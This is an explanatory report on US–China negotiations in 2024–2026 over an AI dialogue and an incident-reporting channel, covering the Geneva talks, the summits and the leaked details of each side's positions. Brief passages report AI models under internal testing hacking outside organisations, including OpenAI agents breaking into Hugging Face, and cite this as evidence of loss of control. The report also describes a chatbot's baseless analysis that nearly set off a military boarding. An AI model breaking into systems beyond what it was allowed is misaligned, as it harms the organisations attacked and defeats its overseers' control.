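# US–China Talks on Responding to AI Incidents, September to November 2026

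## How AI safety became a subject of US–China talks

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China negotiated over what each should tell the other when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. In September they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which Beijing calls the AI Dialogue and Washington the SI Dialogue (for "super intelligence"), and to open a channel to communicate about such incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The two governments' only earlier official talks on AI, in 2024, stopped after one meeting.

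Accounts of these talks use some diplomatic terms. Track One talks are between governments, while Track Two talks are between people outside government, such as scholars, business leaders and former officials. A readout is a government's published account of a meeting, so two readouts of the same meeting can differ a good deal. A deliverable is a result that officials prepare in advance for leaders to announce at a summit.

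### The Geneva talks of May 2024

In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and announced that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. The two countries' leaders had never publicly acknowledged the subject before, according to the *New York Times* article *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026). Xi and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared convinced of the need for an emergency AI hotline, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that the Chinese leaders believed in the idea but felt much less urgency about it than the Americans did.

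The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials also attended. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The American readout, Watson's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), lists the other Chinese bodies present: the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

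Both governments called the exchange constructive, but their readouts otherwise have little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had protested US restrictions on China's AI sector and called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted, though few people had expected any.

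At the meeting, the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls, the US rules that limit which AI chips Chinese buyers may obtain. Sullivan attributed this to Chinese officials' view that almost any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap.

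Later accounts disagree about whose fault this was. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the chip controls lifted. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, argues in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) holds that generalists ran the channel on both sides and that neither team was backed by an institution with both the skill to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and authority over them. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the round "shambolic" in the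 podcast *From Geneva* (2026), because nobody had aligned the two agendas beforehand.

Hass's explanation fits the published record best. Beijing sent its science and industry ministries, so a lack of technical officials cannot fully explain the outcome, and the two governments' readouts describe the meeting very differently. Nearly all the inside accounts are American, though, and even those are not uniformly negative. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, acknowledges that Geneva brought no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

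Officials had described Geneva as the first of several meetings, but no second round took place in Biden's remaining eight months in office. The two governments did produce a statement in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan says took more than a year to negotiate. At that pace, and with an American election approaching, a second round on the harder questions was unlikely whoever won. The usual explanation for the lack of a second round is instead the change of president. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested, since their approach to AI was far more laissez-faire. The State Department envoy's post also disappeared in the transition.

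### What changed by the spring of 2026

The second Trump administration treated AI as a race and gave winning it as a reason to loosen regulation. A powerful model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek at first reinforced that view when it arrived in early 2025. Until then, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the *New York Times*, the United States had not worried much about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of its lead. DeepSeek made policymakers see that Chinese AI could affect American national security. They responded by competing harder, but the same fact is also a reason to talk. As Singer puts it, people can misuse a model to catastrophic effect whether a company built it in San Francisco or in Shenzhen, and US rules cover only the company in San Francisco.

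How far the American lead in AI had shrunk depends on the measure. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best US model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers. Such a ranking is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that Chinese models were a matter of months behind. US private investment in AI, however, was some 23 times China's. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the *Los Angeles Times* that leaders of China's top laboratories complained of scarce computing power, and that some thought they might never catch up.

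That ability became the issue in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it publicly. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. The company gave access to a small group of firms, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became available. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

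China was not among those with early access to the model, and this raised fears that attackers could use the technology against Chinese software and financial systems, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 13 May. The market research firm IDC China warned of a "generational gap" in AI defences between China and the West. So Beijing worried about facing such a model without having one of its own, while Washington worried about who else might get one.

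Chinese institutions had also begun to take extreme risks more seriously by this time. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which ran its own tests for such risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. This weakens the old complaint that only one side believed in the problem, but the two sides still had a conflict of interest over hacking. Axios reported in May that the National Security Agency, which runs many US espionage operations, was already trying out Mythos. Anthropic had accused Beijing the previous November of using its Claude models in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

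### The Beijing summit of May 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, AI was only one item in a list of promising areas for cooperation. The first sign of formal talks came on 6 May 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering them, with Bessent leading for the United States and no Chinese counterpart yet named. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) summarises the three risks that the newspaper said were under consideration: unexpected failures of frontier models, uncontrolled behaviour by autonomous weapons, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 10 May US officials told reporters that they wanted to explore a "channel of communication" on AI at the summit.

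China then proposed a formal mechanism under Bessent and Liao Min, China's vice finance minister, according to one source whom Chen describes as briefed on China's outreach. Chen wrote that expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI and the Trump administration had only just begun to favour safety vetting for advanced models.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May for a summit with Xi. Only China put in writing what the two leaders agreed on AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said on 19 May that they had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. However, Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on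 AI guardrails.

Most of the American account came from Bessent. In a television interview during the summit, he said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, Bessent counted the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm the subject or the timetable.

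Bessent's protocol was narrower than the list in the *Wall Street Journal*. Telling a rival that one's own model has malfunctioned is much more uncomfortable for a government than policing third parties to keep models away from criminals, and neither Bessent nor Guo publicly committed to such disclosures in May.

The summit did set a calendar, and that mattered, because each further meeting gave officials a date by which to have something ready:

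- **Beijing, 13–15 May 2026:** Trump's state visit to China.
- **Washington, September 2026:** Xi's return visit, planned for the 24th.
- **Shenzhen, 19 November 2026:** the leaders' meeting at APEC, with China as host.
- **Miami, December 2026:** the G20 summit of major economies, with the United States as host.

### Why the Treasury took the lead

The AI talks grew out of the trade talks, which partly explains the unusual choice of a finance ministry to run them. Associated Press' *Bessent leads U.S. talks with China ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) shows that Bessent was already leading the American side of the trade talks by March 2026. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and trade negotiations with Washington. The trade teams met often and had a working relationship when few other channels did. Researchers at Fudan University consider this the practical reason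 for giving them AI as well, and it would also explain why Beijing put forward a vice finance minister.

Bessent's interest in AI also began with the banks. He was worried about the payment system, and what would happen if an attack stopped institutions from transferring funds, before Mythos added to the pressure, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026). By June he was describing himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy" and the point person on the economic relationship with China, in remarks that Senator Banks's office (2026) republished, and no other cabinet member held both roles. He was not an obvious supporter of AI exchanges with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in Washington that spring, Bessent publicly objected to foreigners telling the United States how to regulate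 AI.

The alternatives were weak. The State Department no longer had the envoy whose office had co-led the Geneva talks. It still had an arms-control bureau that covered emerging technology, but the Asia Society analysts doubt that an arms-control approach suits talks about testing and releasing commercial products. The government's best model-testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no power over the release of models and tests them only when companies volunteer. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

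At the White House, David Sacks, who had shaped Trump's AI policy, stepped back in March. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted a leading role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a deepening clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies, who thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

The arrangement gave the talks a leader with access to the president, which the Geneva talks had lacked, but less expertise. The Asia Society analysts expect Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. They see the same problem in China, where the Foreign Ministry can speak on AI abroad but lacks the rank and technical capacity to direct the bodies that govern it at home. Having the trade teams handle AI also put it next to export controls, the subject the Chinese delegation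 had steered the 2024 meeting toward.

### June to August 2026

Bessent's four to eight weeks passed without a meeting. Washington spent much of June arguing over its own AI rules. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of hacking ability. The following week the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and as a result its Mythos and Fable models were withdrawn for some weeks. On 11 July, Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, could still report few details of the promised dialogue.

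In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked outside organisations, which strengthened the case for an emergency line. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calling the break-in "by far the most visceral evidence" yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had still been able to call this danger theoretical. Also in July, Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, in a speech that otherwise promoted open-source models and a new China-led organisation for AI cooperation.

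On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks in September, probably before Xi's visit, citing five people familiar with the plans (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). Bessent would lead the US side. According to a summary in Quartz (2026), China planned to take about a month to decide which ministries to send, and wanted technical rather than political talks. If so, China was now asking for the kind of meeting that Singer says the Americans had prepared for in 2024. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to attempt little more than defining basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

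Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, held a video call of more than an hour with He Lifeng at the end of July to prepare for Xi's visit. In late August, at a meeting of G20 finance officials in North Carolina, Bessent again described the AI agenda as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. At about the same time, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions: Washington should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should show that any rules it proposed would bind American companies too. Many observers read these conditions as Beijing's own.

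## What the two governments agreed in September 2026

### The New York talks of 20 September

American and Chinese officials next took up AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank took no part in the talks. The bank had lent the space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown Manhattan.

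Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to "any cross-border activity" and said more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In May he had spoken only of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The new proposal would require more of both governments, because an incident a government had to report might well have begun inside one of its own companies.

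He did not explain how the mechanism would work. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he said the AI dialogue itself now existed and might meet again in about two months. Earlier in the month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. They planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

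The Chinese side was much more reserved. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), discusses AI only in its last sentence and does not mention a notification system. So on 21 September the notification system was an American proposal that Beijing had neither accepted nor described in public.

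Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. This removed the subject that had dominated the 2024 Geneva meeting, but it also meant Beijing had to discuss AI safety without discussing the policy it most wanted changed.

Analysts disagreed about how much trust such a mechanism needs. The two governments had little. Twelve days before the meeting, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying American models. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, thought an alert system could come first, because the two governments need only acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities. Sun seems right about setting one up, which requires little of either government, but using it is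 harder. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considered the mechanism within easy reach but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively.

### What Trump and Xi said about AI in Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade, and held talks with Trump on Thursday the 24th. Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that he stressed in public that day an obligation to keep AI always "under human control", the position he had taken in Shanghai in July. *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he also said the two countries shared a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good".

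According to China's readout of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Because misuse and abuse are things that people do with AI, this wording is closer to Bessent's concern with criminals and terrorists than to the case of a model that goes wrong in its developer's own tests.

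Trump, by contrast, had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and describes Xi's tone as more measured. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) likewise contrasts Xi's call at the White House for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

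That contrast is real but easy to overstate. Beijing objects to measures that could stop Chinese developers from catching up, so Xi's call for human control was not an offer to slow down either. The two governments later announced a line for reporting accidents, which lets them keep competing because it does not require either to restrain its companies. This is probably why a president who rejected curbs on AI could accept it.

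At the summit, Trump and Xi also extended the two countries' tariff truce by two months, which gave the negotiators more time. The truce had been due to end on 10 November, nine days before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Because the same officials were handling trade and AI, its expiry could easily have pushed AI off their agenda.

### The two texts side by side

Each government published its own list of results. The American one, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is a fact sheet that appeared late on the Friday night. The Chinese one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed on Saturday, with AI as the seventh of its eight points, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi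 agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American clauses on the dialogue and the channel, which match the Chinese ones closely:

| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
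| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" it, for "SI incidents" | The two sides "agree to establish" it, for "AI incidents" |

The ministry's English version of the Chinese list is closer to the American text than to the Chinese original. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese-language version, came out about four and a half hours after the fact sheet. It has no separate word for "bilateral", and it refers to the next "dialogue" where the ministry's English has "exchange". Either officials had agreed on an English wording beforehand or the ministry's translators borrowed from the White House. In both cases, somebody in Beijing probably had access to the American wording, so the remaining differences are unlikely to be translation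 errors.

One of those differences concerns whether the dialogue already exists. The White House referred to it in the past tense, consistent with what Bessent had said in New York. The Chinese original uses the same verb phrase, 同意建立 ("agree to establish"), for both the dialogue and the channel. By Beijing's account, then, the two sides agreed in September to establish a dialogue they had already agreed in May to hold. But both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, presumably the New York talks, so they seem to have regarded the dialogue as under way.

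Both governments wrote only that they had agreed to set up the channel. Going by the published record, they would have had no dedicated line to use if a serious incident had occurred in the last days of September.

A smaller difference is that the American text says "by" November and the Chinese text says "in" November, so a meeting in October would satisfy only the American wording. The Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took the date as a reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's estimate of two months points to the same week. But the leaders' meeting and a session of the technical dialogue are separate events, and neither text links them.

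### The name "super intelligence"

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the new name to Trump's social media posts about disliking the word AI, and he used it in his speech to the United Nations that September. He has said that all US documents will adopt the term, which he called "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

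The Chinese list contains neither the new term nor any agreement to use it, and its Chinese version uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout. Xi may have accepted the name in conversation, or the White House may have presented a polite response as agreement.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but Trump uses it for AI in general, including the models already in use. An "SI incident" in the fact sheet is therefore the same as an "AI incident" in the Chinese list, and the parallel wording suggests that both governments understand the terms that way.

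### What the texts leave out

Each government published three sentences on the dialogue and the channel. Neither defined an incident or set a notification threshold, the level of severity at which one government should alert the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out the missing definition in the fact sheet. Bessent had named a rough threshold five days earlier, when he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but neither list includes it. Read literally, the channel covers AI incidents of every size, and each government may decide for itself which ones to call about.

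The September texts also drop the word "notification". A notification mechanism implies that a government must report an incident, whereas a communication channel only makes it possible to do so. Under the September texts, neither government has to report an incident or answer if the other calls. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also finds it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Beijing may have accepted a channel but refused a duty to report, which would fit its silence after New York. No official has confirmed this, and the Americans may also have preferred the looser wording.

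The two texts also lack the practical arrangements that Sun had said would make a mechanism useful in the first hours of a crisis: designated points of contact, a protocol for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Nor do they name the ministries that would run the line. The next exchange is set for a particular month, but the channel has no deadline.

The announcements do not mention AI companies either, although a company would usually be the first to know that one of its models had broken into another organisation's computers. Harjani called private-sector involvement the missing element in the American proposal. Before the talks, Nikkei had reported the idea of having laboratories share threat information, but the announcements do not include it.

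The same two lists are specific on other subjects. They give a figure of $30 billion for reciprocal tariff cuts, and the White House put China's planned coal imports at 10 million tonnes or more in both 2027 and 2028. Most likely, officials had not yet worked out the details on AI, five days after the United States made its proposal, and left them for the autumn. However, short summit texts often omit such details, and a government may agree on more than it publishes.

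### What kind of commitment this is

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether a document qualifies depends on what the parties intend, whatever they call it. The two governments published separate lists that used different names for what they had agreed and stated no obligations, which is poor evidence that they intended to make a treaty. Bessent had also presented the proposal as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, hours before the fact sheet appeared, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and in the legal sense this was still true the next day.

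The two governments made a political commitment. A government that ignores it breaks no law, but loses some credibility and gives the other a reason to stop cooperating. This has advantages for a subject that changes every few months, because the US Senate does not have to approve anything and officials can begin as soon as they have agreed on who calls whom. But either side can also let the arrangement lapse without formally withdrawing, as happened to the Biden-era dialogue after the change of president.

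The Chinese list suggests that the commitment on AI was less firm than the one on trade. The two heads of state "give instructions that" the trade results reached by their negotiators "be implemented", but the point on AI includes no such instruction. The list's title covers "deliverables and understandings" without specifying which points are which. The dialogue, which has a name and a date, comes closer to being a deliverable than the channel does.

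Washington also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". China has long wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, so Kratsios was ruling out the direction Beijing might most like such talks to take. His objection does not apply to an incident channel between the two governments, which may have appealed to both partly because it leaves their dispute over global rules unchanged.

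ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. For AI, that depended on whether officials below the leaders now met and worked out the details.

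### The separate memorandum on military crises

The Chinese ministry added a paragraph about the armed forces below its eight points. The two militaries plan a memorandum of understanding on preventing crises and communicating during them, which they want to conclude "as soon as possible". They will also keep searching for the remains of US servicemembers who went missing in China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) introduces this as an addition to the eight outcomes. Several news stories, including CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported it in the same sentence as the AI channel, so readers could easily mistake the two for parts of one arrangement.

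The memorandum and the AI channel are separate. The memorandum is between the two militaries and concerns crises in general, with no reference to AI, while the AI channel came out of talks led by finance and trade officials. A memorandum of understanding is usually not legally binding, but it would give both militaries one agreed text to work from, and the ministry, at least, attached some urgency to it. Neither government had announced plans for a document on the AI channel.

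The September texts do not specify how the two governments would handle an event that was both a military crisis and an AI incident. The risks that they had reportedly considered for their AI talks in May included uncontrolled behaviour by autonomous weapons. Neither government has said which line its officials should use if, for example, an autonomous drone of one country struck a ship of the other.

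## What was reported about the October and November talks

### The South China Morning Post report of 23 October

On 23 October 2026, four weeks after the Washington summit, the *South China Morning Post* of Hong Kong cited unnamed sources as saying that American and Chinese officials were holding technical talks to settle the details of what their leaders had agreed. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), with a summary that called AI cooperation a "potential deliverable" for the leaders' meeting in November.

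The incident framework under negotiation covered AI incident response, information exchange and regular dialogue. In September, the two governments had already announced the dialogue and agreed to open an incident channel. Information exchange was the main addition, since the September texts mention only exchanging views on risks and benefits. "Incident response" also sounds broader than a channel, because it would include what officials do after one government calls the other, such as finding out what happened or getting a developer to shut a model down. The sources may have meant all of that, or they may have been using the term loosely to mean the channel.

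The link to Shenzhen was tentative. Officials evidently hoped to give Trump and Xi something to announce, but calling it a "potential" deliverable committed nobody, and no result in Shenzhen could have proved the sources wrong. The headline's reference to a "race to shape" the agenda also suggests that, with less than four weeks to go, the two sides were still competing over what the talks should cover.

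Bessent had already said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss the risks of AI and communication about incidents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. The October report added that officials had kept working between the two summits and were trying to finish something in time for the second.

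### What each side wanted to discuss

The American interest in AI-directed cyberattacks had emerged in early September, again through unnamed sources. One of them told Reuters, in the version of the story carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, that the Americans had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. That approach would leave much of the work to the companies, which suits a government whose own model-testers can examine only what developers volunteer. The "information exchange" in the October framework may have come from this proposal, although nobody has confirmed this.

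If the October talks were technical, Beijing got the format that Quartz described it as seeking in July, but that is little evidence of what it wanted the talks to achieve.

Chinese commentary gives some idea of the likely disputes. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay by Wang Zhiyuan that the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished on 28 September, treats the dialogue as settled and the channel as still a concept. Wang writes that Beijing had not made clear which Chinese body would answer the line, and that the main disagreement was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. According to Wang, China insists on reciprocity, so Washington cannot set the notification threshold alone. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the condition CCTV published in August that any rules Washington proposed should also bind American companies.

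Wang also suggests that the channel originated in an incident CNN reported on 18 September. According to CNN, American special forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East after an analyst's AI chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York two days after CNN's story.

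The dates do not support the connection Wang draws. Reuters had reported in July that AI talks would take place in September, so CNN's story cannot have prompted them. The near miss could have influenced American officials, who presumably knew about it long before CNN did, but neither government has linked it to the talks. The near miss is still a good reason to have a channel, because a mistaken boarding could have turned into a military confrontation before either government understood that a chatbot had caused it.

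### How much the October report proves

Earlier leaks about these talks had been fairly reliable on timing. The July report of talks in September proved correct. On 4 September Chen reported, citing two sources, that Bessent would lead a dialogue in the middle of the month. A Treasury spokesperson replied that no meeting was planned. Sixteen days later Bessent met the Chinese delegation, despite the denial.

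The same sources were less accurate about the form of the talks. They had described the first official discussions of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, but AI came up at a trade meeting instead. The idea that laboratories should police themselves did not appear in the September texts either. Given that record, the *South China Morning Post*'s sources were probably right that technical talks were under way. Their hopes for a deliverable deserve less weight, because they depended on decisions that Trump and Xi had yet to make. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that AI was also a subject when the two leaders met on 19 November.

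China stood to gain from the impression that a deal was close. It was hosting the summit in Shenzhen and wanted it to succeed. The Asia Society analysts point out that in May, only Beijing had presented the AI dialogue as a formal result. Negotiating a framework with the United States also presents China as an equal in AI, whatever the framework contains.

Bessent had reason to want visible progress, because he had promoted the AI talks in May and they started more than two months later than he predicted. Negotiators on either side could gain leverage from a newspaper story, because dropping an item looks like a retreat once the press has called it a likely result. An opponent of the talks might also have leaked the plan to warn people in Washington who shared Kratsios's dislike of anything resembling global governance.

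The American government needed the talks more than an agreement. Former officials told Chow in July that discussions on AI safety offered Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington would gain that insight even if the leaders had nothing to announce, which is one reason continuing technical talks are weak evidence that a deal is approaching.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

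Nine days before the leaders met, Bessent publicly described much of the reported agenda at a New York gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit organisation that promotes contacts between the two countries. He said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as Reuters quoted him in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

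Bessent said in November that Washington and Beijing had also agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. This went further than the September texts, which do not mention alerts. In New York, he had proposed notification of incidents that could affect national security. Public statements still did not define which incidents would qualify.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the channel was to let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The warning would come from the government of the country where the model was developed. That government is likely to have the best information, because it can question the developer, but it also has the most to lose by admitting what happened.

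He claimed agreement on the channel but was more cautious about testing models before release, saying, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models." Each government could describe how it looks for dangerous abilities without disclosing what it had found in any particular model. Washington could describe the voluntary testing under Trump's June order.

Comparing testing methods is a different kind of information exchange from the one in Reuters' September story, in which laboratories would have shared information to prevent attacks. That information is useful only if it arrives quickly. Officials can compare testing methods at a scheduled meeting, and neither side has to reveal a current weakness. The label in the October report could cover either kind of exchange, and the testing proposal looks much easier to agree on.

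Bessent also expected to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This was the point in his speech closest to Xi's own language about human control, so it was perhaps the easiest for Beijing to accept, but it was also the vaguest. The two governments' 2024 statement on human control covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent was speaking of AI as a whole, and such a general agreement could leave each government free to decide what human command requires.

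The speech is better evidence than the October report because the official in charge of the American side was speaking from prepared remarks. He mentioned a dialogue, a channel for alerts and an exchange of testing practices, which roughly match the three parts of the framework. He had an interest in making the coming summit sound worthwhile, and his hosts were likely to welcome good news about relations with China. But he also told them to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries and warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. The speech establishes what Washington wanted from Shenzhen, but not that Beijing had agreed to alerts or an exchange on testing.

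### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials spoke about AI in more general terms during these weeks. On 17 November EconoTimes compared Bessent's remarks with the Foreign Ministry's September summary and noted that the summary does not list testing before release or human authority over decisions.

Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's meetings of senior officials that year, spoke on the subject in Shenzhen the same day. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the members had held in-depth discussions on "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI". He also said they had reached an important consensus and had discussed for the first time how data drives the growth of AI. His remarks show that China, as host, was happy for AI safety to be a theme of the week, but they do not show what it had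 agreed with the United States, because he was speaking about all the APEC members.

*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi himself promoted cooperation on AI on 18 November, as Trump was arriving in the city. That made the two leaders likely to discuss the subject. But a general appeal for cooperation is compatible with a channel that carries no duty to report, which is all Beijing had accepted in September.

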